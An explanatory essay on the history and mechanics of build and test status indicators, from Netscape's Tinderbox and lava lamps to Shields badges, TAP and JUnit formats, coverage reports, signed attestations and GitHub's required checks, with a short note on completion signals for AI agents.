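# Build and test status indicators: how they became trusted, gamed and standardized, and what they teach about completion signals for AI agents

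## What has to happen before software reports "passed"?

A build or test status indicator is a short display, such as a green check mark, a percentage or a small image reading "build passing", that shows the result of an automatic software check. Software teams have relied on such indicators since the 1990s to decide whether code is sound enough to use or merge. A series of programs produces the display, and nearly every one discards some of the previous one's output.

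### The basic terms

Programmers write software as source code, which a computer generally cannot run until other programs have translated it and joined its parts, a process called the build. Building a single file takes one command, but building a large product can take most of a day. According to Steve McConnell's *Daily Build and Smoke Test* (1996), Microsoft's Windows NT 3.0 had 5.6 million lines of code in 40,000 source files, and a complete build took as many as 19 hours on several machines. McConnell pointed out that without some test of the running program, a daily build shows only that the code compiles. Teams now commonly treat automated tests as part of the build, though each project still decides what counts as "broken".

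A test is a short program that runs part of the product and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. For example, a test of a sales-tax function might supply a price of $9.99 and a rate of 8% and assert that the answer is $10.79. If the function returns anything else, the test fails. A test suite is a product's whole collection of tests, and it checks only the behaviour for which somebody wrote an assertion. The programmer Martin Fowler writes in *Continuous Integration* (2024) that when the tests are green, people should be confident that the product contains no significant bugs, though he concedes that tests do not prove the absence of bugs.

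Teams keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores successive states of the code. Each exact state is called a revision. In Git, a developer creates a revision by making a commit, and each revision has a long string of letters and digits that identifies it.

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging everyone's changes into one shared line of code, the mainline, and automatically building and testing it each time. Fowler asks for a merge at least daily. IEEE's short reference entry, *Continuous integration*, adds that the practice depends on a build that a machine can run from a clean copy with no manual steps, and on tests that people trust enough to act on. Many teams also run their CI service on unmerged changes. Fowler does not count that as continuous integration, but it produces the green marks on proposed changes.

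### From a commit to a green mark

Suppose a developer corrects the rounding in the tax function. She runs the tests on her own machine, commits the change and sends it to GitHub as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge. A CI service then takes over. *Oops, My Tests Broke the Build* (Beller, Gousios and Zaidman, 2017) described this process on Travis CI, a service that built open-source GitHub projects for free, and analysed the logs of 2,640,825 builds of Java and Ruby projects. After each push, Travis fetched the latest commit on the branch. If the developer had pushed three commits together, Travis would have built only the third, and the first two would have had no results of their own.

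GitHub can attach a test result to the developer's own last commit or to a test merge, which is a trial combination of her change with the mainline. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* says that the test merge must pass if it has a status, and that otherwise her own commit must pass. A pass on her own commit doesn't show whether the change works with whatever her colleagues have merged in the meantime. Fowler gives an example in which one developer moves some logic out of a function and into every place that calls it, while another, who has not seen the edit, writes a new call without that logic. Each change works alone, and only a test run on the combined code exposes the fault.

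Next the service prepares a clean environment with an operating system, a version of the programming language, and the libraries the product needs. On Travis, a failure at this stage produced the status "errored", while a failure during the build or the tests produced "failed", a distinction that a red mark alone doesn't show. An errored build has run no tests, so *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016), a study of pull requests, drew no conclusion from it about the quality of a change.

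A green mark doesn't describe the environment the tests ran in, which can affect whether they pass. Beller and colleagues compared jobs that ran the same code in different environments. In 11.4% of builds (15.6% for Ruby and 2.3% for Java), at least two jobs had different test outcomes. Some of those differences came from flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code, and the study did not separate them from differences caused by the environment.

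The service then compiles the code and starts the tests. The median build in Beller and colleagues' sample ran 248 of them. The amount of detail in the log depends on the build tool. Maven, a Java build tool, prints how many tests ran, failed and were skipped, whereas the competing tool Gradle may print only the name of the step when nothing fails. The final status omits these details with either tool. About a fifth of the projects never ran a test in CI, and a build that only compiles gets the same green status as one that satisfies a thousand assertions.

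Like every process, a test run gives the operating system an integer called an exit code when it ends. According to GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, zero becomes "success" and any other integer becomes "failure". A test runner normally returns zero when none of the tests it ran has failed, so disabling a failing test has the same effect on the exit code as fixing the software.

By default, a shell script continues after a command fails and returns the exit code of its last command, so an earlier failure can go unreported. If the tests fail and the next line successfully copies a log file, the script returns zero. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) examined 92 public reports of jobs that showed success despite failing in some way, and 17 of them involved ignored non-zero exit codes. One remedy is to add the line `set -e`, which makes the script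 stop at the first failing command.

A check can also pass because it checked nothing. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that finished in 48 seconds and reported PASS, although one section had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. A database was not ready, so the affected cases produced no result. The gate counted violations only among the cases that had results, found none, and passed. This went on for about two weeks. The fix compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The build turned red on the next run. The paper covers a single deployment, so it doesn't show how common the fault is, but any rule that passes when it finds no violations will also pass when there is nothing to check.

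### How several results become one

One change usually starts several jobs, each with its own exit code, because developers want to test several environments at once. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of testing every combination of four Ruby versions and three Java versions, which takes twelve jobs. The builds in its data had between one and 252 jobs, with a median of three.

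Somebody has to decide how these results add up. On Travis one broken job normally broke the whole build. GitHub applies a similar rule when it combines the statuses attached to a commit:

- failure, if any of them is an error or a failure;
- pending, if any is still outstanding or none exists;
- success, if the latest status from every source is success.

The word "latest" matters here. A rerun that passes replaces the earlier failure, and the combined status keeps no trace of it.

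Three jobs now test the tax change from the earlier example on versions 12, 14 and 16 of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The first two jobs end with exit code 0 and the third with exit code 1. The code, tests and exit codes are the same in every row below.

| Combining rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every job must succeed | Red |
| The version 16 job may fail | Green |
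| Merging requires only the version 12 job | One red mark on display, merge allowed |

The second row corresponds to a real Travis setting called `allow_failure`. Gallaba and colleagues found a build of a Ruby project, rubycas-client, that passed while 33 of its 38 jobs failed. The developers allowed these failures because they were still working on support for several versions of Ruby and the Rails framework, and they withdrew the permission once the failing jobs began to pass. But somebody who saw only the green mark could not tell this from neglect.

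Whether a job that never runs blocks a merge depends on how it was skipped. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job counts as "Success" and does not block a merge, even when the check is required. So if the version 16 job were set to start only after another job, and that other job failed, GitHub would skip the version 16 job and might allow the merge. But when a filter skips the entire workflow, the file that defines the jobs, GitHub leaves its checks "pending" and blocks the merge.

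A red mark may also hide other failures, because when one action fails, GitHub cancels those running alongside it and skips later ones.

Finally, the result appears beside the commit, with a link to whatever detail the service supplied. GitHub keeps the data behind a check for 400 days, then archives it, and permanently deletes it ten days later.

### Three uses of the same result

The developer who fixed the rounding treats the result as information and has no reason to fool herself. She can find most of what the status leaves out by opening the log, which shows which assertion failed and on which version, and she can rerun the job if she suspects the machine. Her colleagues use the result in much the same way. Fowler recommends a display that the whole team can see, so that everybody knows at once when the mainline breaks.

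People outside a project may also judge its quality by the test result. Someone choosing between two libraries may take a green badge on one as a sign of care, without knowing which tests ran or whether any did. The project gets some diffuse benefit from looking healthy, but a user who installs the library will soon have better evidence of how well it works.

When a result is used as a gate, a program compares one word with a short list of accepted values to determine whether a step such as a merge can proceed. If a repository's owners make a check required, GitHub blocks the merge until the check's status is "success", "skipped" or "neutral". Fowler describes a related arrangement in which the CI service holds new commits on a separate branch and moves them to the mainline only after a green build.

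Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A passing test suite is fair evidence of sound code when people try to write sound code and then run the suite to check it. Using the suite as a gate weakens that evidence more than other uses do, because the author can't merge without a green result, often faces a deadline, and can merge however the result was produced. The author also tends to control what produces it, and can delete an assertion, mark a job as allowed to fail, or rerun it until it passes. On GitHub, anyone with write access can even set the state of a status check directly, though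 owners can guard against this by accepting a required check only from a particular app. Most developers presumably do none of this, since a reviewer may notice the deleted test and the team has to live with the faulty code, but a gate gives them an incentive to game the result that they don't have when it is only for their own information.

Software changes increasingly come from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as editing files and running commands. A work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. In one trial from *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated workplace, Claude Opus 5.5 had to find out which jobs in an experiment had failed and why. It made 20 tool calls, then emailed the person who had asked to say that two of the five jobs had failed, one with exit code 137 after running out of memory and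 the other with exit code 1 after passing its deadline. A grader then compared the email with a fixed list of correct answers. Ordinary work seldom comes with such a list, and a program that acts on an agent's result needs more than a prose report. A completion signal is a machine-readable statement that a task is finished, together with evidence that a program can check.

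## Why did developers come to obey a red or green build?

In the 1990s most teams had no program that blocked changes, so developers could in principle ignore a failed build. But at Microsoft and Netscape, a failed build could get someone out of bed or stop a whole department from adding code. Many of the habits behind today's red and green marks began with those companies' rules for failed builds.

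### The daily build

In the practice that McConnell's *Daily Build and Smoke Test* describes, a team rebuilds its whole product every day and then gives it a smoke test, a quick check of whether the program "smokes" when it runs. A good build has to meet at least four conditions:

- every file, library and other component compiles;
- all of them link, which means that they join into one program;
- no serious bug prevents the program from starting or makes it hazardous to use;
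- the program passes the smoke test.

The smoke test can start as a check that the system prints "Hello, World" and grow with the product until it takes an hour or more. It should exercise the system from end to end, but a build counts as good if it is stable enough for proper testing, even if it isn't ready to ship.

Daily builds also made faults easier to trace. If the product worked on day 17 and failed on day 18, a change made in between broke it. On a product as large as Windows NT 3.0, four people worked full-time on the builds.

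McConnell advised teams to require whoever broke the build to fix it before doing any other work. Many groups added a penalty, often a joke. Some gave each "sucker" a lollipop, which had to stay taped to their office door until the build worked again. Others made the culprit wear goat horns or pay $5 into a morale fund. Late in projects such as Windows 95 and Excel, developers wore beepers and could be called at 3 a.m. if they broke the build. But McConnell warned that people stop taking the rule seriously if the build breaks too often. Mozilla later had a similar problem.

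### Tinderbox and the closed tree

Netscape, a leading browser maker of the 1990s, had a harsher routine. O'Duinn (2014), in *farewell to tinderbox*, recalls that at 10 each morning the release engineers gathered the previous day's changes and built them together for the first time. Everyone who had added code the day before had to be in the office by then to help with debugging, and nobody could add more until the build succeeded. That took anywhere from a couple of hours to all day, and occasionally several days.

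Building twice a day would have halved the number of changes to search through but interrupted everyone twice as often. In April 1997 the release engineers avoided this problem with Tinderbox, which automatically built the latest code over and over and posted the results on a web page for the whole company. O'Duinn calls it the first or second CI server, depending on whether a similar system at the computer maker SGI came earlier. The SGI system reportedly announced who had broken the build in a synthesized voice over the building's loudspeakers.

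Netscape later released its browser code to the public as Mozilla, the open-source project that now makes Firefox, and released Tinderbox with it. According to Mozilla's archived guide, *tinderbox*, each client machine ran an endless loop in which it fetched the newest code, built it and tested it. The machine sent one e-mail when a build began and another, with the status and the full log, when it ended. The second e-mail opened with a few lines for the server to read, which gave the name of the source tree (the shared body of code), the build date and a status such as "success".

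The server turned these messages into a grid, with a column for each type of build and the newest results at the top. Successful builds were green and failed ones red. At one time failures also appeared in black with animated flames. Thunderbird's *Care and Feeding of the Tree* explains that this is why Mozilla developers still say a broken tree is "burning". A separate column, headed "guilty", named everyone who had added a change to the shared code.

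Suppose that Ana checks in at 9:45 and Ben at 10:15:

| Time | Guilty | Linux | Windows | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | | green | red | green |
| 10:15 | Ben | | | |
| 10:00 | | green | green | green |
| 9:45 | Ana | | | |

A developer was no longer a suspect once a row above their name was green in every column. Ana is therefore cleared, and the red Windows result points to Ben. If a third developer had checked in at 10:20, the result would have pointed to both Ben and that developer. Any developer could investigate by clicking "L" in the red box to open the build log, or "C" to list what had changed since the previous build.

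Under the guide's rules, nobody could check in code while any build was broken, except to fix it. After checking in, developers had to watch the grid until every platform was green. Those who broke the rules too often lost the right to check in. Anyone who broke a build and left a colleague to fix it owed that colleague a bribe, traditionally tequila, though cookies were acceptable.

The threat of losing access probably mattered less than it sounds. In *Continuous Integration and Quality Assurance*, Holck and Jørgensen (2003) studied Mozilla and FreeBSD, a free operating system. Both projects let approved developers add code at any time but required them to integrate it properly, whereas Microsoft managed its builds centrally. In October 2002, 107 people made 2,856 changes to Mozilla's main code. Holck and Jørgensen estimated that FreeBSD withdrew a developer's access less than once a year,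 and did so more to settle problems of cooperation than to maintain coding skills.

Mozilla also put a person in charge of the grid. Each day a community member served as sheriff, watching the results, phoning people about failures and, if necessary, "closing the tree" to new changes. According to Mozilla's *Sheriffing/Sheriff Duty*, sheriffs closed the tree because a build that is already failing can't show whether the next change has broken something else. The sheriff could reopen it before every box turned green, as long as someone had diagnosed the fault and was fixing it, and the tests could catch new faults again. Long closures were also risky, because developers saved up their changes and all landed them at once when the tree reopened. Developers were therefore obeying the sheriff's interpretation of the colours as well as the colours themselves.

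### Green bars and lava lamps

Outside the large companies, the habit spread with extreme programming, a method Kent Beck proposed in the late 1990s that included CI. The software designer Grady Booch had already written of "continuous integration" in 1991. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021) notes that extreme programming limits a build to ten minutes because a team that has to wait longer may give up on CI.

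Extreme programmers also had a private version of the signal. JUnit, a Java testing tool that Beck and Erich Gamma wrote in 1997, displayed a progress bar that stayed green while the tests passed and turned red when one failed. A programmer could run the tests every few minutes and see the result before anyone else saw the code. But the bar showed only the results from that programmer's machine, so colleagues had to trust the programmer's report of them.

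CruiseControl, released in 2001, gave ordinary teams a shared server that built the code and reported the outcome. *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* (Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues, 2016) calls it the first CI system, although Tinderbox was four years older. The paper credits the wider acceptance of CI to a 2000 article in which Fowler called for an automated build ending in a plain "yes" or "no".

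Busy developers often don't look at web pages or e-mails that report build status. Pagers get their attention, but ADTmag's *Tinkering with build notifications* points out that pagers reach only a few people and bring only bad news. On 1 April 2004 Alberto Savoia, the founder of Agitar Software, published a half-joking article about "extreme feedback" devices, including a pair of lava lamps wired to the build system. The green lamp came on when the build and all the tests succeeded, and the red one when anything failed. Coding Horror's *Automated Continuous Integration and the BetaBrite LED Sign* quotes Savoia as later saying that the joke had become a useful tool, because glancing at a lamp was easier than opening the CruiseControl page.

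The same post quotes Michael Swanson, whose team used a glowing orb. The project had about 175,000 lines of code and more than 600 unit tests, and a single failed test made the orb pulse red. Swanson compared the effect to a fire alarm. Everybody first asked "who broke it?", and the team piled guilt on the developer responsible, "all in good fun, of course". CruiseControl.NET, a version of CruiseControl for Microsoft's programming tools, then listed the code checked in since the last successful build, which usually made the fault easy to find.

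### What gave the colour its authority

Nobody ran an experiment on why developers obeyed the build, but differences between the cases suggest an answer. JUnit's bar had the same colours as Tinderbox, but it could influence only the person who ran the tests. When the build ran on a separate machine, developers could no longer excuse a failure by saying the code worked on their own computer, and everyone had the same result to argue about. Because the log was open, a developer who doubted a red result could look for the error instead of disputing the result.

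Besides immediate consequences, developers needed a quick way to find out who had broken the build. When Netscape's 10 a.m. build failed, all new work stopped, but a whole day's changes were mixed together, so it could take a crowd of people until evening to learn whose problem it was. Under Tinderbox, work still stopped, but developers also got a short list of names. The lava lamp showed no names or logs, so a team that wanted to act on a red lamp had to look up both in CruiseControl.

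A list of names helps developers trace a failure only while the list is short. By 2007 many of Mozilla's "hourly" builds contained almost as many changes as Netscape had seen in a day in 1997, and developers were again losing hours to each failure. O'Duinn describes how Mozilla replaced 86 specialized machines with pools that grew to about 5,500, so that each change could ideally have its own build, and arranged the results by change instead of by time. Even when a failure can be traced to one person's change, that person's name may be misleading. *Why do Automated Builds Break?*, a study of one company that included interviews with 28 engineers, found that build failures correlated with the number of people contributing to a branch at once, the type of work and people's roles. The way a manager divided the work may therefore be part of the cause.

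For developers to obey a build result, it also has to be right most of the time. Mozilla ran builds on separate machines, published the logs, named the people whose changes might be at fault and closed the tree when a build broke, but its developers still learned to ignore some failures. *Continuous integration at Mozilla* (Ruderman, 2009) describes people so used to "random orange", the colour of intermittent test failures, that nobody noticed new faults until there were several. One developer spent two consecutive weekends tracking them down.

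### Does adopting CI improve the software?

A team can obey a build signal even if doing so doesn't help the team. Researchers have mostly tested whether CI helps by comparing open-source projects before and after they adopted it, or by comparing adopters with non-adopters.

*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, 2015) examined 246 projects for the year before and the year after each adopted Travis CI. After adoption, teams merged 20.5% more pull requests from their own core developers each month, in a regression that controlled for team size, project age and popularity, and the amount of code and tests.

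The paper also reports that teams rejected 42.3% fewer pull requests from core developers and 26% fewer from outsiders, but its coefficients imply smaller falls of about 30% and 21%. In this kind of model, the coefficient of −0.353 for core developers multiplies the expected number of rejections by e^−0.353, or about 0.70.

Vasilescu and colleagues studied software quality in 42 projects that labelled their bug reports consistently. After the projects adopted CI, core developers reported 48% more bugs, while reports from outsiders showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that CI helps a team find bugs and does not harm users. But more reports could also mean more bugs, and the result for outsiders is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 76% (coefficient 0.164, standard error 0.206).

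All these projects adopted CI, so the comparison also can't separate its effect from other changes under way at the time. Baltes, Knack and colleagues (2018), in *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects*, compared 93 projects that adopted Travis CI with 60 that didn't use CI. The median share of commits that merged other work rose from 0.14 to 0.19 in the Travis CI projects, but it also rose in the others, so CI may not have caused the increase. After adoption, developers did not commit more often, and any reduction in the size of their changes was negligible.

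Hilton and colleagues compared release rates among projects drawn from the 1,000 most popular on GitHub. Projects with CI released 0.54 versions a month, against 0.24 for those without. But the adopters were releasing 0.34 a month before their first CI build, so about a third of the gap predated CI. Popularity may explain some of the rest. In the study's wider sample of 34,544 projects, about 70% of the most popular group used CI, compared with 23% of the least popular, and popular projects have other reasons to release often.

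Pull requests with a CI result were also accepted a little sooner, after a median of 5.2 hours instead of 6.8, but teams merged 23% of them, compared with 28% of those without a result. Hilton and colleagues suggest that CI had exposed the bad ones. Vasilescu and colleagues had found fewer rejections with CI and counted that as a benefit, because outsiders could fix their code after seeing the test results. Both explanations are plausible, but if a higher and a lower merge rate both count as success, we can't use the merge rate to judge whether CI works.

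The wider literature has similar weaknesses. Soares and colleagues reviewed 101 studies from 2003 to 2019 and collected 125 claims, mostly favourable, about the effects of CI from 38 of them. Eleven papers linked CI to higher productivity, but five of those scored no more than two out of four for rigour. Of the 101 studies, 43 gave no criterion for deciding whether a project used CI. This matters because some projects set up a CI service and then rarely commit, build or test. Felidré and colleagues named this "Continuous Integration Theater" in 2019, and *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) uses the same term.

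In *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023) tried to go beyond correlation. They drew a diagram of causes and effects from earlier research and checked it against 74 projects with CI and 74 without. The data contradicted five of the ten predictions they tested, so they revised the diagram until it fitted. In the final version, CI affects bug reports both directly and through more frequent commits and more discussion. But they list no test of whether CI and bug reports are related once the other factors are held fixed, so the direct link rests on the earlier studies. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of bugs reported. On this evidence, the case that CI helps teams merge and release faster is stronger than the case that it reduces bugs.

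The diagram also includes overconfidence as a possible harm, because developers who trust the automated checks too much may take less care themselves. Soares, da Costa and Kulesza could not measure this from project records. In Hilton and colleagues' survey, 87.71% of the developers who gave reasons for using CI said it made them less worried about breaking the build. How much of that relief was justified depends on how good their tests were, which the survey didn't measure.

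### The incentive to hide failures

In a discussion of the lava lamps on the site Slashdot (2004), one reader remarked sarcastically that software development really needed a way to assign blame and keep people under pressure. Such pressure has a weakness. Goat horns and closed trees are punishments for a visible red result, so a developer can avoid them either by fixing the fault or by hiding it, for example by disabling the test.

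The pressure also falls on people who did not cause the failure. At Mozilla, any of the 86 specialized machines could close the tree by failing. O'Duinn recalls that engineers, under pressure to let developers add code again, patched the machine hastily instead of repairing it properly, and it failed again when the patch gave out. According to Ruderman, Mozilla usually marked unreliable tests "skip" and hoped to understand them later. Ruderman thought this better than distracting everybody with false alarms, but it also meant that those tests could no longer catch real faults.

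Chad Austin of IMVU, an online chat company, defended strict blocking in a comment on Ruderman's post. IMVU's system refused all commits while the build was red, so every engineer it blocked had a reason to help with the repair. Whoever had broken the build then had to send round a "five whys" analysis, which traces a failure back through successive causes. Austin wrote that the builds improved over time as a result, but his is one insider's account and doesn't include how often anyone disabled a test. Forsberg (2014), in the abstract of an industry talk, reported far fewer broken builds and a test pass rate near 100% after a move to continuous building and testing. A team that hid its failures could report the same results, so these usual measures of success can't show whether developers fixed the code or disabled tests.

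Mozilla's projects have since made failures harder to hide and easier to admit. Thunderbird, Mozilla's e-mail program, requires a bug report for every disabled test, so that somebody can repair it and turn it back on. For Firefox, Mozilla's *Tree Closures and What They Mean for Developers* says that sheriffs now remove the failing change and reopen the tree, and the author gets the failure details and can try again. Today, sheriffs most often close the tree to new changes while they wait for test results, which usually takes less than an hour and implies no blame. In 2009 Ruderman had proposed going further by testing every change before it joined the shared code, so that a failure would delay only its author.

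## How did build status become a badge and a condition for merging code?

Netscape's grid and the lava lamps showed build results to people who already worked on the product. Open-source projects also needed to show results to strangers, and GitHub needed the results in a form a program could act on. Over the years, services and volunteers settled on common ways to draw a build result, store it in a file and make a merge depend on it.

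### One design for every badge

A hosted CI service such as Travis gives each project a web address that returns a small picture of its current build status. The address stays the same when the status changes, so a developer can paste it just once into the README, the text file that introduces a project. Bahmutov wrote in *Project status badges* that every CI server had this feature.

According to Travis CI's *Embed Status Images*, the badge normally shows the status of the most recent build on the project's default branch, but a developer can choose another branch. Pull request builds don't affect the badge, and it reads "unknown" if the default branch has never had a build.

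Other services offered badges for test coverage, outdated dependencies and download counts, and each service designed its own. In 2013 Shields, a volunteer project, set out to replace them with a single design. Its README showed four common badges enlarged to 400% and described them as hardly legible at normal size and "completely inconsistent". The project proposed a label on the left and a value on the right, as in "build | failing", "coverage | 80%" or, for donations, "tips | $2/week".

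Shields' *Specification* (2014) is less than a page long. It calls for one descriptive word and one piece of data, and forbids advertising. The label side is always dark grey, while the value side is coloured to suit the data, such as green for a successful build and red for a failed one. The specification requires the font Open Sans and describes Arial as "a sloppy Helvetica ripoff", but it has no rule about when a project may display the word "passing". Shields also lets people make badges with any text they like, so a project can display "build | passing" even if it has no build.

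The design caught on, and Shields now serves more than 1.6 billion images a month.

### Why Bitcoin Core removed its badge

Bitcoin Core is the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network. Until June 2019 its README had a Travis badge, and the project included that README in the source code archive for each release.

If someone downloads the archive for version 0.18.0 and opens the README some months later, the badge shows a build of the developers' later work, because the image is loaded live from Travis. The badge can therefore be red even if 0.18.0 passed every test, or green even if that version failed.

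In the pull request *doc* (2019), MarcoFalke called the badge "useless" in the archive for this reason and proposed deleting it. Another contributor, flack, pointed out that Travis could return the right image if the developers edited the badge's URL for each release. Adding `?branch=0.18` would select the branch for that release series, and `?tag=v0.18.0` would select the exact release, since a tag is a lasting name for one revision. Only the tag would reliably match the archive, because the branch would change with every later fix.

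Nobody took up the suggestion, which would have added a step to every release. Three reviewers approved the deletion, and MarcoFalke merged it about four hours after proposing it. One developer, kallewoof, agreed with the change but thought that an author merging his own work so quickly set a bad precedent.

Travis was also unreliable at the time, which may have made the badge easier to give up. A day earlier, MarcoFalke had proposed in *travis* (2019) to drop the service altogether because it had "stopped working for no apparent reason". In October 2020, sushant-varanasi reported in *Update Automated Testing part* (2020) that the README still mentioned Travis although the project had its own CI system.

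MarcoFalke also argued that the project didn't need the badge, since GitHub already links each commit and tag to its own CI results. That helps people who read the code on GitHub, but not someone who has only the archive.

### Test results that a program can read

A CI service can get "passed" or "failed" from an exit code, but to list the tests it needs their results in a form it can read. The Test Anything Protocol (TAP), which began with the programming language Perl in 1988, is one of the oldest such formats. A TAP file for the sales-tax function might look like this:

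```
TAP version 14
1..5
ok 1 - 8% on $9.99 gives $10.79
ok 2 - 0% leaves the price unchanged
not ok 3 - a negative price gives an error
ok 4 - rates from the live tax service # SKIP no network
not ok 5 - prices in yen # TODO not written yet
```

The second line is the plan, which gives the number of tests. Each later line must start with "ok" or "not ok". Under the Test Anything Protocol's *TAP14*, test 3 fails the run, but the program reading the file must not count test 4 or test 5 as failing. Once the developer fixes test 3, the run will pass even though only three of the five tests have succeeded.

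The plan lets the reader detect missing results. If the test program crashed after the second test, the reader would find three results missing and fail the run. It must also fail a run that has no plan, and it should fail one whose exit code isn't zero. But a test program may print the plan at the end, after counting the tests it ran. The reader can then still detect a file that breaks off early, but not a test that never started.

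According to the Test Anything Protocol's *TAP History*, Perl's test tools did not check exit codes until 1996. That year they also gained a way to mark a whole test file as skipped. Before then, they counted a skipped file as a pass.

Many more tools use JUnit-style XML, which is named after the Java testing tool but first appeared in Ant, a Java build tool. Testmo's *Common JUnit XML Format & Examples* calls it the de facto standard, but adds that it has no official specification. Here is a failed test:

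`<testcase name="negativePrice"><failure message="no error" /></testcase>`

The format has no word for "passed", so a test counts as passed unless its entry contains `skipped`, `failure` or `error`. For example, `<testcase name="negativePrice" />` is a pass. If a faulty tool left out the `failure` element, a failed test would appear to have passed. In TAP, a line without "ok" or "not ok" doesn't count as a result, so there would be fewer results than the plan lists.

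Without an official specification, the JUnit report format has split into dialects. A developer's comparison, *notes junit compatibility*, lists details that Jenkins, a widely used CI server, accepts but Ant forbids, including the number of assertions in a test. The *JUnit Tests Report Reference* from cocotb warns that one Jenkins version of the format doesn't allow a test's file and line number in the usual place.

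Neither TAP nor JUnit-style XML requires a results file to identify the revision the tests ran on. Testmo's full example includes a commit, but only as an optional property with no required name. A results file copied out of the CI service may therefore have the same problem as Bitcoin Core's badge.

### Coverage reports

Coverage tools record which parts of a program ran during the tests. Cobertura XML was originally a format for Java, but *Cobertura coverage visualization*, from the code-hosting service GitLab, notes that most coverage tools can now produce it. GitLab uses these files to colour each changed line green if the tests ran it and red if they didn't.

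The sample report in gcovr's *Cobertura XML Output* describes a C++ file with seven executable lines. The tests ran six, so the `line-rate` is 0.857. One line contains a decision with two possible outcomes, called branches, and the tests reached only one, so the `branch-rate` is 0.5. A project could correctly advertise its coverage as either 86% or 50%.

LCOV, a set of tools for C and C++ programs, writes a plainer text file. `DA:7,0` means line 7 never ran, and the entry for each source file ends with the number of lines found (`LF`) and the number that ran (`LH`). According to LCOV's *geninfo*, the tool collects branch data only if the developer asks for it. Developers can also mark lines in the source code to exclude them from the report, so those lines don't count against the percentage.

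LCOV can store a checksum for each line of source, which is a short code computed from the line's text. The checksums keep users from combining coverage data from different versions of the source. This option is off by default.

Even when two tools write the same format, their figures may not be comparable. Some tools leave out branches that can never go the other way, and LCOV's manual warns that this complicates comparisons. Cobertura's only specification is a short file that lists the permitted elements. *Annotations.Cobertura*, from another coverage tool called gnatcov, notes that the format can't express gnatcov's measurements accurately.

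### What a signature adds

Anyone who can edit a TAP or coverage file can change its result. A signed attestation makes such a change detectable and identifies exactly what the result applies to. The open-source project in-toto publishes a common format for these attestations, and GitHub's tool *actions/attest* uses it.

The outer layer is an envelope that holds the encoded statement and one or more signatures. The statement names a subject and gives its digest, a string of characters computed from the subject's contents. Changing even one character of the contents changes the digest. The subject is often a file, but it can also be a revision, because in-toto accepts the digest of a Git commit. The rest of the statement is the predicate, the claim about the subject.

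Suppose that a CI service signs a test result for the corrected tax function. The predicate has the six fields from `result` down:

| Field | What it holds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and digest of the thing tested | The commit with the rounding fix |
| `predicateType` | The kind of claim | Test result, version 0.1 |
| `result` | The overall outcome | PASSED |
| `configuration` | References to the files that set up the run | The project's CI settings |
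| `url` | A link to the run | The page with the log |
| `passedTests` | Names of tests that passed | Three names |
| `warnedTests` | Names of tests that gave warnings | None |
| `failedTests` | Names of tests that failed | None |

The statement has no list for skipped tests. If the project has five tests and the statement names three, a reader has to compare those names with the test suite to find the other two.

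SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security specification that uses in-toto's format for a different claim, called provenance, about how somebody built a file. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains its two parts. The first, `buildDefinition`, describes the inputs:

- `buildType` identifies the general procedure for the build.
- `externalParameters` holds the settings that came from outside the build system, such as which repository to build.
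- `internalParameters` holds the settings that the build system controls.
- `resolvedDependencies` lists the source code and other materials that the build used.

The second part, `runDetails`, identifies the builder and the run, and can include start and finish times. Provenance doesn't contain test results, but it could link Bitcoin Core's archive to the commit it came from, and a test-result statement could link that commit to its tests. Someone with only the archive could compute its digest and follow both links, which the badge didn't allow.

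A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the signing key signed the statement and that it hasn't been altered since, but not that the statement is true. If a script loses the exit code of a failed test, the CI service will still sign "PASSED", and the signature will be valid. A dishonest builder can also sign false statements. *package v1* gives SLSA's definition of a builder, which covers everything that people have to trust "to faithfully run the build and record the provenance".

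An attestation can also record which rules the verifier applied. An early version of SLSA's *Verification summary* lists a result of PASSED or FAILED, the verifier's identity, and the address and digest of the policy. A reader can look up what "passed" required if the policy is still available.

These formats are still optional. SLSA recommends its own but doesn't require them, and in-toto describes its framework as still under development.

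### From a warning to a blocked merge

The results that GitHub displays beside each commit began as a feature called commit statuses. According to GitHub's *Commit Status API*, an outside service could mark a specific commit as "pending", "success", "failure" or "error", and add a description and a link. The service couldn't change a status, but it could add a newer one, and GitHub displayed only the newest. Unless the state was "success", the merge button showed a warning but still worked.

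Repository owners can now make a result required, so that a failure blocks the merge instead of only showing a warning. GitHub has also added checks, a more detailed kind of result that can include logs and comments on particular lines of code. Its own CI service, GitHub Actions, produces checks.

While a check is under way it has a status. Any service can use "queued", "in_progress", "completed" and "failure". GitHub reserves five others for GitHub Actions:

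- "requested" means that the check exists but isn't in the queue yet.
- "pending" means that it is at the front of the queue, but too many others are running.
- "waiting" means that a rule about deployment is holding it back.
- "expected" means that GitHub is waiting for a first report.
- "startup_failure" means that a group of checks failed while starting.

A completed check also has one of eight conclusions:

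| Conclusion | Meaning | Satisfies a required check? |
|---|---|---|
| success | The check succeeded | Yes |
| neutral | The check finished with a neutral result | Yes |
| skipped | The check did not run | Yes |
| failure | The check failed | No |
| timed_out | The check ran out of time | No |
| cancelled | The check stopped before it finished | No |
| action_required | Somebody has to do something first | No |
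| stale | GitHub gave up because the check took too long | No |

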